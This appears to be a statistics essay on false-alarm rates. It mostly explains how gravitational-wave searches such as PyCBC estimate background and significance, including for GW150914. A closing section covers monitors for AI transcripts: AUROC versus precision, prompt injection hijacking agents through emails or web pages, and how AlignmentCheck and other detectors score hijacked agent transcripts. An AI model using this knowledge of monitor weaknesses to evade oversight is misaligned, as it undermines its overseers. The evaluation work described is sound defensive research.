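⟨s|h⟩(t) = 4 ∫ s̃(f) h̃*(f) / Sₙ(f) × e^(2πift) df

Here s̃(f) and h̃(f) are the data and the template broken down by frequency, the asterisk marks a complex conjugate, and Sₙ(f) is the power of the detector's noise at each frequency. Dividing by Sₙ(f) gives little weight to frequencies where the detector is noisy. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the size of this result, scaled by the template's own strength:

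ρ(t) = |⟨s|h⟩(t)| / √⟨h|h⟩

In steady Gaussian noise, ρ² averages 2. Wherever ρ peaked above 5.5, PyCBC recorded a trigger, which is a possible signal in one detector.

A loud glitch can produce a high SNR without looking much like the template, so PyCBC also checks the shape of the match. It splits the template into p frequency bands, chosen so that a real signal would contribute equally to each. Let z be the filter's output for the whole template, including its phase, so that ρ = |z|, and let zᵢ be the part from band i. The chi-squared test measures how unequal the parts are:

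χᵣ² = p/(2p − 2) × Σ |zᵢ − z/p|²

The result is close to 1 for a signal that matches the template, and much larger for most glitches. PyCBC uses it to reduce the SNR of poor matches:

ρ̂ = ρ / [(1 + (χᵣ²)³)/2]^(1/6) if χᵣ² is above 1, and ρ̂ = ρ otherwise

It then discards any trigger whose re-weighted SNR, ρ̂, is below 5.

This penalizes the crudest glitches severely. If a glitch puts its whole match into one band, χᵣ² is about ρ²/2, and ρ̂ is about 1.6 no matter how loud the glitch is. A glitch that covers more of the template is harder to remove. If it has an SNR of 20 and spreads its match evenly over 8 of 16 bands, χᵣ² is about 13 and ρ̂ is about 6.1, so the trigger survives.

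The previous searches used 16 bands for every template. Abbott and colleagues found that they could suppress more glitches by using 0.4 × f^(2/3) bands, rounded down, where f is the template's frequency in hertz at its loudest point. Templates that peak at low frequencies were still a problem because they have few cycles in the range where the detectors are most sensitive, which makes them hard to tell apart from a short disturbance.

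PyCBC then compares the triggers from the two sites. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light, so it takes at most 10 milliseconds to get from one site to the other. PyCBC allows 5 more milliseconds for timing errors, and keeps a pair of triggers only if they are within 15 milliseconds of each other and come from the same template.

Coincidence removes nearly all of the remaining noise. Suppose that a template triggers by chance once an hour at each site. The triggers can be up to 15 milliseconds apart in either direction, so accidental pairs occur at a rate of

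(1/3,600 s) × (1/3,600 s) × 0.03 s

or about once in 14 years. With hundreds of thousands of templates, though, a search would still produce many such pairs.

PyCBC ranks the surviving pairs by a combined score:

ρ̂_c = √(ρ̂_H² + ρ̂_L²)

where H and L stand for Hanford and Livingston. One loud event can trigger thousands of neighbouring templates, so the program keeps only the highest-scoring pair in each 10-second window. The pairs that are left are the search's candidates.

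A search that rejects noise better can detect more distant sources. Usman and colleagues compared PyCBC with its predecessor by adding simulated signals to two weeks of older LIGO data. For low-mass systems, at a false-alarm rate of one per century, PyCBC could detect signals in a volume of space 20% larger in one week and 30% larger in the other. The SNRs of the simulated signals hardly changed. The gain came from a quieter background, and it was larger in the week with more glitches.

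### Why the noise has to be measured

Gravitational-wave searches can't calculate their false-alarm rate from theory, because nobody has a complete model of the glitches in detector noise. Without one, there is no way to calculate how often glitches will pass the chi-squared test and happen to coincide. If the noise were steady and Gaussian, theory would be enough. The chance that a given template exceeds an SNR of ρ at a given moment would be e^(−ρ²/2), which is about 1 in 4 million for an SNR of 5.5 and 1 in 10⁸⁷ for an SNR of 20. But Usman and colleagues show a glitch from an older LIGO run that produced SNRs of about 1,000. They suspect an instability in the detector's control systems, but the cause is unknown.

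Gravitational-wave searches cannot measure their false-alarm rate by running the detectors with no signals present and counting the false alarms, because nothing shields a detector from gravitational waves. Any recording long enough to be useful may contain real signals, including ones too weak to recognise.

### Time shifts

Time shifts get around this by pairing triggers that occurred too far apart to come from the same gravitational wave. Suppose a template has a trigger at Hanford 1,000 seconds into the data and another at Livingston an hour later, at 4,600.304 seconds. If PyCBC subtracts 3,600.3 seconds from all the Livingston times, the two triggers are 4 milliseconds apart and pass the coincidence test. The program scores this false pair as it would a real one and adds it to the background.

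The smallest shift is 0.1 seconds, so the two triggers from a real signal no longer count as a pair after any shift. They start at most 10 milliseconds apart, so shifting leaves them at least 90 milliseconds apart and they fail the test. A template resembles a shifted copy of itself only for shifts of up to roughly one millisecond, so steps of 0.1 seconds also produce different accidental pairs from one shift to the next.

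The amount of background grows with the square of the observing time. If T is the observing time and δ is the step between shifts, each moment at Hanford can be paired with about T/δ different moments at Livingston. The total background time is therefore

T_b = T × T/δ = T²/δ

Sixteen days is 1,382,400 seconds, which allows about 14 million pairings for each moment. The formula gives about 1.9 × 10¹³ seconds, or 606,000 years, close to the 608,000 years that Abbott and colleagues report. Doubling the data would quadruple the background.

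PyCBC uses the same list of triggers for all ten million shifts, so it doesn't have to filter the data again for each one. For each template, it checks how far the gap between two triggers is from a multiple of 0.1 seconds, which finds the accidental pairs for all the shifts at once. In the comparison on older data, the coincidence stage took 9.9 of the 530 days of processor time.

Earlier searches used far fewer time shifts. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, in *Search for gravitational waves from galactic and extra-galactic binary neutron stars*, used 40 on LIGO data from 2003. Forty shifts can't establish a false-alarm probability much below 1 in 40. That was enough for this search, which found no gravitational waves, because its two loudest candidates each had a false-alarm probability of about 20%. The search also found more loud coincidences than the shifts predicted, but the excess disappeared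 when the team kept the best-fitting trigger from each cluster instead of the loudest. The team concluded that its background estimate was sensitive to reasonable changes in the procedure.

### From a count to a false-alarm rate

Suppose that n_b background events score higher than a candidate. With a single background for the whole search, the candidate's false-alarm rate is

FAR = (1 + n_b) / T_b

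The extra 1 comes from the same argument about ranks that produces the conformal p-value. Usman and colleagues derive the formula in four steps, on the assumption that every candidate is noise:

1. By the argument about ranks, the chance that at most n_b of the N_b background events beat a given candidate is (1 + n_b)/(1 + N_b).
2. With N_e independent candidates, the chance that at least one of them ranks this high is 1 − [1 − (1 + n_b)/(1 + N_b)]^(N_e).
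3. Nobody knows N_e in advance. Noise should produce candidates at the same rate in the real data as in the shifted data, so N_e follows a Poisson distribution with mean N_b × T/T_b.
4. Average the result of step 2 over that distribution. N_b is very large, so N_b + 1 is practically equal to N_b, and N_b cancels out.

The result is the false-alarm probability, the chance that noise produces at least one candidate this strong during the observing time:

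false-alarm probability = 1 − e^(−T(1 + n_b)/T_b)

This is the Poisson form from the first section, with np replaced by the false-alarm rate multiplied by the observing time. Unlike the rate, the probability depends on how long the search lasted. A candidate with a false-alarm rate of one per year is unremarkable in a year of data but fairly surprising in a week of data.

The second step requires independent candidates, so PyCBC keeps only one per 10-second window in both the original and the shifted data. The Poisson formula also requires the counts of background events in consecutive shifts to be independent. In the GW150914 paper, Abbott and colleagues tested this by comparing the number of events scoring above 9 in consecutive shifts. If the counts were independent, the scaled differences between them would have a variance of 2. The measured variance was 1.996.

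### GW150914

A faster search, which looks for bursts of any shape, had already detected the event on September 14, 2015. The PyCBC team had chosen its settings using data from before September 12, and it froze them as soon as the other search reported the event. This ruled out the uncounted trials that come from adjusting an analysis until a candidate looks significant.

PyCBC found the event with the same template at both sites, 7.1 milliseconds apart. The values of χᵣ² were 1 at Hanford and 0.7 at Livingston, which is an excellent match. The re-weighted SNRs were 19.5 and 13.3, so the combined score was

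√(19.5² + 13.3²) = 23.6

No background event scored as high, which makes n_b zero. The table follows the calculation from there.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observing time, T | | 16 days, or 384 hours |
| Background time, T_b | about 10 million shifts | 608,000 years |
| Smallest measurable probability in one class of templates | T/T_b | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The same for the whole search | multiply by 3 classes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
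| Limit on the false-alarm rate | 3/608,000 years | 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or 1 in 203,000 years |
| Significance | one-sided bell curve | 5.1σ |

The last line only translates the probability into the units that physicists are used to. It does not assume that the noise is Gaussian.

All these figures are limits set by the amount of background. When n_b is zero, the probability for one class takes its smallest value, T/T_b, which equals δ/T, or about one divided by the number of shifts. A signal twice as strong would have had the same 5.1σ significance. The true false-alarm rate was probably much lower, because GW150914's trigger at each site had a higher re-weighted SNR than any other trigger at that site, so no shift could have paired two noise triggers from those 16 days and reached 23.6.

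GW150914 contributed to its own background estimate. When PyCBC shifted the data, the event's loud Hanford trigger sometimes coincided with ordinary noise at Livingston, and its Livingston trigger with noise at Hanford. These pairs formed a long tail of high scores. The team kept them when it assessed GW150914, because it could not assume in advance that the event was real. After accepting the event, it removed those pairs before assessing weaker candidates.

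The second-strongest candidate, LVT151012, shows how the method works when the background contains events louder than the candidate. Its false-alarm rate was 0.44 per year, or one in 2.3 years. With three classes and 608,000 years of background, this implies about 89,000 louder background events in its class. Over 16 days, the rate gives a false-alarm probability of about 2%. Abbott and colleagues considered this low enough to justify a closer look but too high to claim a detection.

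A second program, GstLAL, analysed the same data without time shifts. It estimated the distribution of noise triggers at each site separately and calculated how often noise triggers at the two sites would coincide by chance. Its false-alarm probability for GW150914 was 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, thousands of times lower than PyCBC's limit. But GstLAL had sorted the templates into 248 groups of about a thousand each, and its calculation relied on the assumption that noise was equally likely to trigger any template within a group. Without that assumption, the smallest probability it could establish was about 10⁻⁸. The collaboration couldn't rule out that the assumption was wrong, so it quoted PyCBC's weaker figure.

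### Which trials need a correction

A Bonferroni correction for this search would have to count every template at every moment. Even at ten moments per second, that is about 3.5 trillion trials, nearly all of which overlap with others. PyCBC needs neither this number nor an estimate of how many trials are effectively independent. Each shifted search goes through the same templates, applies the same cuts and keeps one candidate per window, so noise has as many chances to produce a high score as in the real search. Physicists at the CDF experiment did much the same when they ran their whole scan on simulated background. PyCBC has the advantage of using real noise, including glitches.

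The factor of 3 corrects for a choice the team made about how to compare scores. Noise affects some templates much more than others. In data recorded shortly before the search, low-frequency templates had a long tail of high-scoring noise triggers even after the improved chi-squared test. In a single shared background, this tail would have buried weaker signals in all the other templates. The team therefore divided the templates into three classes and compared each candidate only with background from its own class:

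- light systems, with a chirp mass below 1.74 times the Sun's (chirp mass is the combination of the two masses that has most effect on the signal);
- heavier systems whose templates peak at 220 Hz or above;
- heavier systems whose templates peak below 220 Hz, the class that contained GW150914.

Each class can produce its own false alarms, so PyCBC multiplies the rate by the number of classes.

Separating the classes can greatly lower a candidate's false-alarm rate despite this factor of three. Suppose that 10 background events from the light class and 10,000 from the other two classes score higher than a candidate in the light class. A shared background would give the candidate a false-alarm rate of 10,011/T_b. With separate classes the rate is 3 × 11/T_b, about 300 times lower. For a candidate in the noisiest class, separation can instead raise the rate by up to a factor of three, because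 most of the higher-scoring background events are in its own class.

The table lists the ways in which the search multiplied its chances of a false alarm, and how the analysis dealt with each.

| Source of extra chances | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 16 days of data | The false-alarm rate is multiplied by the observing time |
| 250,000 overlapping templates | Already in the background, because every shifted search uses them all |
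| Many triggers from one disturbance | Only the best pair in each 10-second window counts |
| Three classes of template | Explicit factor of 3 |
| Choice of settings | Fixed on earlier data and then frozen |
| Two search programs | No combined correction; the collaboration quoted the more cautious result |

The correction can be divided unequally among the classes. According to the methods paper for *GWTC-5.0*, GstLAL now combines a search for ordinary black holes and neutron stars with one for much heavier black holes. It gives the first a weight of 0.94 and the second a weight of 0.06, based on the expected number of detectable signals from each, and divides each false-alarm rate by the weight. This raises the rates by about 6% in the first search and about 17-fold in the second. Because the weights add up to 1, the combined search still produces false alarms at the stated rate. PyCBC's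 factor of 3 corresponds to giving each of three classes a weight of one third.

### Searches without classes

Nitz, Capano and colleagues (2018), in *1-OGC*, reanalysed all of that first observing run without using classes. They modelled the noise triggers from each template as a falling exponential whose steepness varied across the template bank, and used the model to lower the scores of candidates from glitch-prone templates. A given score then meant roughly the same thing anywhere in the bank, so all candidates could share one background without a trials factor. They also checked whether the differences in strength, phase and arrival time between the two sites' signals were plausible.

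With these changes, the false-alarm rate of LVT151012 fell from one in 2.3 years to one in 24 years, but the limit for GW150914 weakened from one in 203,000 years to one in 66,000 years. The limit weakened because the team had split the data into periods of about five days to save memory and disk space, not because the signal was less clear. Five days of data yield only about 59,000 years of background, since the background, T²/δ, grows with the square of the observing time T.

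Nitz and colleagues also calculated the false-alarm rate for LVT151012 within a smaller part of the template bank, which covered binary black holes like those already detected. This rate was one in 446 years, lower than for the full search because it counted false alarms only from that region. They state that it does not describe the search as a whole. They used it only for comparison with the rate of real signals in the same region, which gave a 97.6% probability that the event was astrophysical.

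PyCBC still uses time shifts when there are more than two detectors. When the Virgo detector in Italy is also running, the program creates false triple coincidences by taking pairs from two detectors and shifting the data from the third. A false alarm can then come from all three detectors or from any of the three pairs. PyCBC measures the false-alarm rate for each of these four combinations at the candidate's score and adds the rates. This sum serves the same purpose as a trials factor, but it also accounts for differences in noise between the combinations.

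Since 2023 PyCBC has also accepted candidates seen by only one detector. There is no second detector's data to time-shift against, so PyCBC estimates their false-alarm rate by fitting a falling exponential to the scores and extending the curve beyond the data. It never assigns such a candidate a rate below one in 1,000 years, however high the score.

Each search program produces its own false-alarm rates, and the collaborations do not adjust the rates in the catalogue to account for running several programs on the same data. If a reader accepts every candidate with a false-alarm rate of one per year or lower in at least one of four programs, noise could produce up to four such candidates a year. The number would be smaller if the same glitches caused false alarms in more than one program.

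### Two assumptions

Time shifts give the right background only if noise at one site is independent of noise at the other. A disturbance that reached both sites at once would create a coincidence in the real data, but shifting the data would remove it. The measured background and the false-alarm rate would then be too low, and the coincidence would look more significant than it was. In the 2003 search, Abbott and colleagues left out 385 hours when only the two detectors then at Hanford were running, because the two shared a vacuum system and the same local disturbance could have affected both.

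The other assumption is that the noise stays similar throughout the period. A shift can pair a quiet day at one site with a noisy day at the other, which changes the number of accidental coincidences. Suppose both detectors produce 10 triggers per hour in the first half of a run and 1 per hour in the second. The real rate of accidental coincidences is proportional to the average of 10 × 10 and 1 × 1, or 50.5. Shifts that mix the two halves thoroughly give 5.5 × 5.5, or 30.25, so the estimated background is about 40% too low. If one detector is noisy only while the other is quiet, the real figure is 10 × 1, and the estimated background is about three times the real rate.

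This limits how long a period astronomers can use. The amount of background grows as T²/δ, so a longer period gives much more of it, but the detectors also have more time to change. According to Usman and colleagues, a 5σ detection needs at least about 15 days of coincident data with shifts of 0.1 seconds. The GW150914 search had only slightly more. Coherent WaveBurst, which also uses time shifts, now compares each candidate with background from the surrounding one or two weeks.

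## Tests of the gravitational-wave method and its limits

The 608,000 years of background for GW150914 came from pairing the triggers from 16 days of data in new ways, millions of times, so the estimate draws on only 16 days' worth of glitches. Researchers have tested this kind of estimate with theory and simulated data, and the catalogues now provide a further check.

### Why extra shifts stop helping

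Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues (2009), in *On the background estimation by time slides*, calculated how the error in the background changes as a team adds shifts. They divided the observing time into N short bins, each as wide as the window for a coincidence. In any bin, noise sets off a trigger with probability p in one detector and q in the other, so the expected number of accidental coincidences is Npq. If a team averages the count over R shifts, the variance of its estimate is

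variance ≈ Npq × (1/R + p + q)

The 1/R term is ordinary counting error, which shrinks as the team adds shifts. The other two terms stay the same because the team has only one recording from each detector. If Hanford happened to produce 5% more triggers than its long-run average, every shift will contain about 5% too many coincidences, and averaging over more shifts will not remove the excess.

Dividing by the square of the mean puts the result in terms of counts. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of triggers in the two detectors, then

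(fractional error)² ≈ 1/(R × Npq) + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

Wąs and colleagues worked through two cases, both for a run of about four months in which noise produces one coincidence every three years. In the first, each detector has about 4,500 triggers. The error is 32% with 100 shifts and levels off at 2% after roughly 20,000 shifts. In the second, one detector has a single trigger and the other has about 20 million. The error is about 100% after ten shifts, and more shifts do not reduce it, because a detector that produced one trigger could easily have produced none or two. The formula closely matched the scatter in 500 simulated runs. It assumes that the noise does not change over time.

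For a strong candidate, the uncertainty depends on the number of loudest triggers, which is small. Capano, Dent and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance*, derive a similar rule for small false-alarm probabilities. If four loud glitches at one site supply most of the background pairs that outrank a candidate, the uncertainty is around 50%, even if those glitches appear in thousands of pairs.

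### Real signals in the background

A loud signal's triggers can also contaminate the background, as GW150914's did. The problem had come up in 2010, when the LIGO and Virgo collaborations tested themselves with a fake signal made by moving the detectors' mirrors. The analysts knew only that such a test might happen. They found the signal with high significance, but the exercise raised the question of whether the background used to judge a possible signal should include that signal's own triggers.

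Keeping the triggers from real signals when shifting the data can make a real signal look less significant than it is. The alternative is to remove the triggers of every coincidence in the unshifted data before shifting, although some of those coincidences will be noise. Capano and colleagues compared the two options in a mock data challenge, a test on simulated data for which the organisers know the right answer.

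The challenge had 14 experiments, each with its own mix of noise and signals, and the organisers simulated 100,000 observing runs for each. A run lasted a million seconds, or about 12 days, and had about 10,000 triggers per detector, which led to about ten accidental coincidences. In some experiments the noise followed a simple exponential, in others it was modelled on real detector data, and in "extreme" ones it mixed several kinds of glitch. The signals came from merging neutron stars, and their average number ranged from zero to about three per run. Three teams, each with a slightly different algorithm, estimated the false-alarm probability of the loudest coincidence in every run, once with each option. The teams did not know the noise distributions, but the organisers did and could calculate the exact probability.

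Four experiments contained no signals. In such data, a valid method should report a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 or less in one run out of 10,000. The estimates that kept all triggers passed this test, but those that removed coincidences produced such low values about three times too often in three of the experiments and about seven times too often in the one with realistic noise.

In a run without signals, the loudest coincidence is accidental, and it sometimes includes one detector's loudest glitch. If the team removes that glitch from the background, it discards its best evidence that noise can be so loud. The other detector's 10,000 triggers each have a coincidence window 0.1 seconds wide, so together these windows cover about a thousandth of the run. The loudest glitch therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a coincidence, and the estimates started to go wrong at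 about that probability.

In experiments with signals, the better option depended on whether the estimates were judged by their mean or their median. When all triggers were kept, the median estimate agreed with the exact value in most experiments, but the mean tended to be too high. When coincidences were removed, the mean was right, but the typical estimate for a rare event was too low. The mean can be higher than the typical estimate because a few estimates are far too high. For example, if the right answer is 1, nine estimates of 0.5 and one of 5.5 have a mean of 1 and a median of 0.5.

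When signals were common, keeping all triggers nearly always gave estimates of the false-alarm probability that were too high. The worst cases came from signals that were very loud in one detector and weak or undetected in the other. The loud trigger from such a signal can pair with all 10,000 triggers in the other detector, and each of these pairs may outrank every real coincidence. The estimated false-alarm probability then stays at about 1 in 1,000. This happened in about 650 of the 100,000 runs in one experiment. In about 500 of those 650, removing coincidences could not have helped, because the loud trigger was not part of any coincidence.

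Neither option could make up for glitches that a run didn't contain. In one of the extreme experiments, a type of loud glitch occurred on average less than once in ten runs. Most teams' backgrounds therefore contained none, and the estimates for the rarest events spanned about four orders of magnitude.

Capano and colleagues recommended keeping all triggers for a first detection, where a false claim would be worse than an understated one. The GW150914 team kept them all.

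Removing GW150914's triggers afterwards made a difference to the weaker candidate LVT151012. PyCBC discarded triggers with a re-weighted SNR below 5, so any accidental pair that included GW150914's Hanford trigger scored at least √(19.5² + 5²), or 20.1. A pair with its Livingston trigger scored at least 14.2. LVT151012 scored just under 10, so all of these pairs would have outranked it. If GW150914's triggers had formed such pairs in 1% of the ten million shifts, they would have added 100,000 events to the 89,000 that already outranked LVT151012, raising its false-alarm rate from 0.44 to about 0.93 per year. The collaborations later accepted the candidate as a detection in their first catalogue and renamed it GW151012.

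PyCBC now does this routinely. According to the methods paper for *GWTC-5.0*, it removes any candidate with a false-alarm rate below one per 100 years before assessing weaker ones. This is much safer than removing every coincidence, because noise produces a candidate that strong only about once a century. GstLAL leaves out ten seconds of data around each candidate that its live search found and people have checked.

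### When the noise changes

A background from last month may not describe today's noise, so PyCBC Live, which analyses data as they arrive, uses only about the last five hours of data. Five hours of data (T) with time shifts of 0.1 seconds (δ) give T²/δ, or about 103 years of background, so PyCBC Live can't measure a false-alarm rate much below one per century. SPIIR, another live search, uses at least a week of background. It also keeps backgrounds from the last day and the last two hours to follow faster changes in the noise.

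A limited background also hides differences between strong candidates. Coherent WaveBurst's background is equivalent to about 1,000 years. GW250114 is the loudest signal yet recorded, with an SNR of about 77. Coherent WaveBurst gave it a false-alarm rate of 0.0012 per year, the same as for a signal with an SNR of 12.

Live searches also have to estimate false-alarm rates before later noise has been recorded. In April 2024 GstLAL reported a candidate, S240422ed, with an estimated false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 years. As more data came in, noise triggers with similar properties appeared, and the estimate rose about a million-fold, to about one in 35 days. In the final analysis, the candidate's probability of being astrophysical was below one half.

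The alerts from that observing period give a rough test of the live false-alarm rates. *GWTC-5.0* lists 114 alerts with a false-alarm rate below one per 30 days, after a trials factor for the number of searches running at once. The period lasted 293 days, so noise should have caused at most about ten of them. The collaborations withdrew nine, six of which were significant in only one program. Five more were weak in the final analysis. Two of these had a probability of being astrophysical below one half, and three no longer met even the catalogue's loosest limit. That makes 14 probable false alarms, somewhat more than expected, although a count that averages ten varies by about three from chance alone.

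### Disturbances that reach both sites

Time shifts cannot reveal a disturbance that hits both sites at once, so astronomers have to look for its cause. A large lightning strike, for example, sends out electromagnetic waves that can travel thousands of kilometres. Each site has magnetometers, microphones, seismometers and radio receivers to record its surroundings. To investigate GW150914, LIGO's staff exposed the detectors to magnetic fields, radio waves, sound and vibration, and measured the detectors' response. They concluded that any outside disturbance strong enough to imitate the event would have shown up clearly on these sensors.

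A program called iDQ now uses such auxiliary recordings to estimate how likely a glitch is at each moment. It relies only on "safe" channels, which a gravitational wave should not affect, because otherwise it could flag a real signal as a glitch. PyCBC uses iDQ's output in its ranking, so a candidate ranks lower if the sensors pointed to a likely glitch at the time. People also examine the data around the strongest candidates, and all of those from the latest observing period passed. These checks work only for disturbances that some sensor detects.

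### Candidates from one detector

Time shifts can't be used for candidates seen by only one detector, so the search programs restrict or penalize these candidates. PyCBC accepts them only from templates longer than 0.3 seconds, because shorter ones are easier to confuse with glitches. A fourth catalogue program, MBTA, accepts them only for chirp masses below seven times the Sun's mass. GstLAL lowers their ranking with a penalty that its developers tuned on simulated signals.

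The programs can give very different results for these candidates. When GW240420_175625 arrived, only the Hanford detector was running. PyCBC gave it a false-alarm rate of one in 13 years and a 98% probability of being astrophysical. GstLAL gave it a rate of 350 per year and a probability of 2%. The catalogue includes it among its stronger candidates because a candidate needs to pass the thresholds in only one program.

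### Measuring missed signals with injections

Astronomers measure a search's recall, the fraction of real signals it finds, by adding simulated signals to the detector data and counting how many the search recovers. These injections are needed because the false-alarm rate does not measure how many real signals the search misses.

A plain percentage would mean little here, because it depends on how far away the simulated mergers are. A search might find 90% of nearby ones and almost none of the most distant. Astronomers therefore report a volume. If they scatter 1,000 simulated mergers evenly through a large region of space and the search recovers 200, the search is as good as one that finds every merger in a fifth of that region. Multiplying this volume by the observing time gives the search's sensitivity, ⟨VT⟩. The expected number of detections is then

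N = ⟨VT⟩ × R

where R is the number of mergers per unit of volume and time. Astronomers can also turn this around and estimate R from the number of signals they found.

For the latest catalogue, four programs analysed the same set of simulated signals, called injections. These were far more frequent than real mergers so that the estimates would be precise. The programs scored them against the background from the data without injections, because the injections would have contaminated the background, as loud real signals do.

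Injections also let developers compare versions of a search at the same false-alarm rate. When PyCBC's developers added a correction for the different combinations of detectors, the search's sensitivity rose by up to 10% at a threshold of one false alarm per year.

The measured recall applies only to the kinds of signal that people simulate. The catalogue's injections are all mergers of black holes or neutron stars, because every confident detection so far has been one. Most of the search templates also assume that the orbit is nearly circular and doesn't wobble. Coherent WaveBurst, which doesn't use templates, can detect some of the signals that template searches miss. It was the only program to find GW240930_234614, with a false-alarm rate of about one every four years. That candidate could be an unusual merger or noise.

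### From a single event to a catalogue

In 2015 the question was whether any gravitational wave had been detected. A false claim would have been a serious embarrassment, so the team needed a very small probability of even one false alarm. The catalogue now has 390 candidates that are each at least 50% likely to be astrophysical. Astronomers use them to study how common black holes of different masses are, and a few false entries do little harm if their expected number is known. This change in standard is the same as the change from the family-wise error rate to the false discovery rate.

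PyCBC calculates p_astro, the probability that a candidate is astrophysical, from the score distributions of real signals and noise and the rate of real signals. It uses injections to estimate the signal distribution and time shifts to estimate the noise distribution, or fitted curves for noise in single-detector candidates. It estimates the rate of real signals from the candidates themselves. An error in any of these estimates changes p_astro. GstLAL's developers recently found that a normalisation error had made the odds of a real signal about 3.6 times too low. Correcting it would raise a candidate's p_astro from 0.50 to 0.78.

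A simpler measure is the q-value, which the statistician John Storey introduced for large sets of tests. It is roughly the share of false alarms expected in a ranked list that ends with a given candidate. Suppose one program runs for a year and finds 100 candidates with false-alarm rates of one per year or less. Noise should account for about one of them, so the weakest has a q-value of about 1%. This calculation requires no model of the signals. But a q-value describes the whole list, and the weakest candidate can be much more doubtful than its q-value suggests. If 99 of the candidates are certainly real and the last is equally likely to be real or noise (a p_astro of 0.5), the expected share of false alarms is only 0.5%.

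The catalogue's thresholds have changed along with its purpose. The first edition included every candidate with a false-alarm rate below one per 30 days in at least one of two programs. Later editions raised the limit to two per day and used p_astro to pick out the likely signals. The third edition studied in detail every candidate with a p_astro of at least 0.5. *GWTC-4.0* (2025) added a second condition, a false-alarm rate below one per year, and noted that both measures can differ considerably between programs. According to *Lurkers at the Threshold* (2026), the aim was to keep false candidates out of the analysis of each source's properties, which takes a lot of time and resources. The new condition left 87 of that edition's 128 new candidates for detailed study.

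*GWTC-5.0*, published in 2026, keeps these thresholds. The table shows how its 1,886 candidates from the latest observing period divide.

| Condition | Candidates | Expected share of real signals |
|---|---|---|
| p_astro of at least 0.5 and a false-alarm rate below one per year | 104 | 88% |
| p_astro of at least 0.5, but a false-alarm rate of one per year or more in every program | 57 | about 70%, from each candidate's highest p_astro |
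| p_astro below 0.5 in every program | 1,725 | 1.9% |

The collaborations' figure of 88% implies that about 13 of the best 104 candidates are false alarms. The false-alarm rates alone suggest at most four a year from the four programs, or about three in the 0.8 years of observing. Even for this strongest group, the two estimates of false alarms differ about fourfold.

The 70% for the middle group is probably too high because it uses the highest of up to four values for each candidate, which is a kind of look-elsewhere effect. GW240828_102340 is in this group because MBTA gave it a p_astro of 0.62, although GstLAL gave it 0.02 and PyCBC 0.03. Of the 161 candidates in the first two groups, 49 reached 0.5 in only one program.

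The collaborations estimate that the third group still contains about 32 real signals. They do not check each of the 1,725 candidates for instrumental causes, but they publish them all so that other astronomers can search the list with additional evidence.

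## Experiments on monitors that read AI transcripts

Gravitational-wave astronomers count false alarms in their detectors' own noise and measure recall with simulated signals. Researchers who build monitors for AI transcripts usually measure both on a benchmark, a fixed collection of transcripts labelled harmful or harmless. The labels make it easy to count missed events and false alarms, but they don't give the precision a developer would get in practice, because harmful transcripts are far more common in a benchmark than in real logs, and the harmless ones may be easier to recognise than those in real logs.

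### A ranking score that ignores prevalence

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half:

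AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the harmful transcript and S⁻ the score of the harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each comparison uses one transcript of each kind, so prevalence does not affect AUROC. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing test sets with different proportions of harmful transcripts, but a monitor with a high AUROC can have almost any precision.

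In the invented store of 100 million transcripts, 10 of them harmful, one monitor might score 1% of the harmless transcripts above all ten harmful ones and the rest below them. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but a reviewer who started at the top of the list would read a million false alarms before reaching a harmful transcript. A second monitor might rank five of the harmful transcripts first and scatter the other five at random. Its AUROC would be only 0.75, but its first five alarms would all be true.

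AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but the false alarms in a large search come from the very top of it. The part of the curve with a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 can add at most 0.001 to the AUROC, yet a rate of 1 in 1,000 already means 100,000 false alarms in this store.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a real case in which a monitor became more useful while its AUROC fell. The monitor used a small language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to predict whether the model would refuse a request. Gao retrained the monitor, focusing only on its performance at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for 10% false alarms, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results and so treats this finding as exploratory.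 A similar attempt aimed at 5% false alarms cut recall from 72% to 57%.

### Monitors for hijacked agents

An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, and hijack the agent if it follows them. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It is unrelated to the simulated signals that astronomers call injections.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, by Mahmoud Abbasi and two colleagues, examines how well monitors detect hijacked agents when attacks are rare. The team first audited eleven published evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the transcripts in test sets that also contained normal ones. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share, and six included no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant work.

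Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests, mainly on the AgentDrift benchmark (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). It contains 12,536 synthetic transcripts of agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of them, including the 5,536 that record successful hijacks.

One of the monitors was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a transcript. Its features were the number of calls to each tool and ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of steps and the share of calls that send or change something; it did not read the text. The team set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it flagged 77% of the attacks and 19% of the harmless transcripts, and its AUROC was 0.879.

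The table compares it with a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls and with AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. At each step, AlignmentCheck uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. It raises an alarm if the model's answer is yes at any step. The precision columns apply the precision formula to each monitor's recall and false-positive rate.

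| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 50% are attacks | Precision if 2% are attacks | Precision if 0.1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 80% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Neural network on tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 94% | 24% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 79% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 74% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

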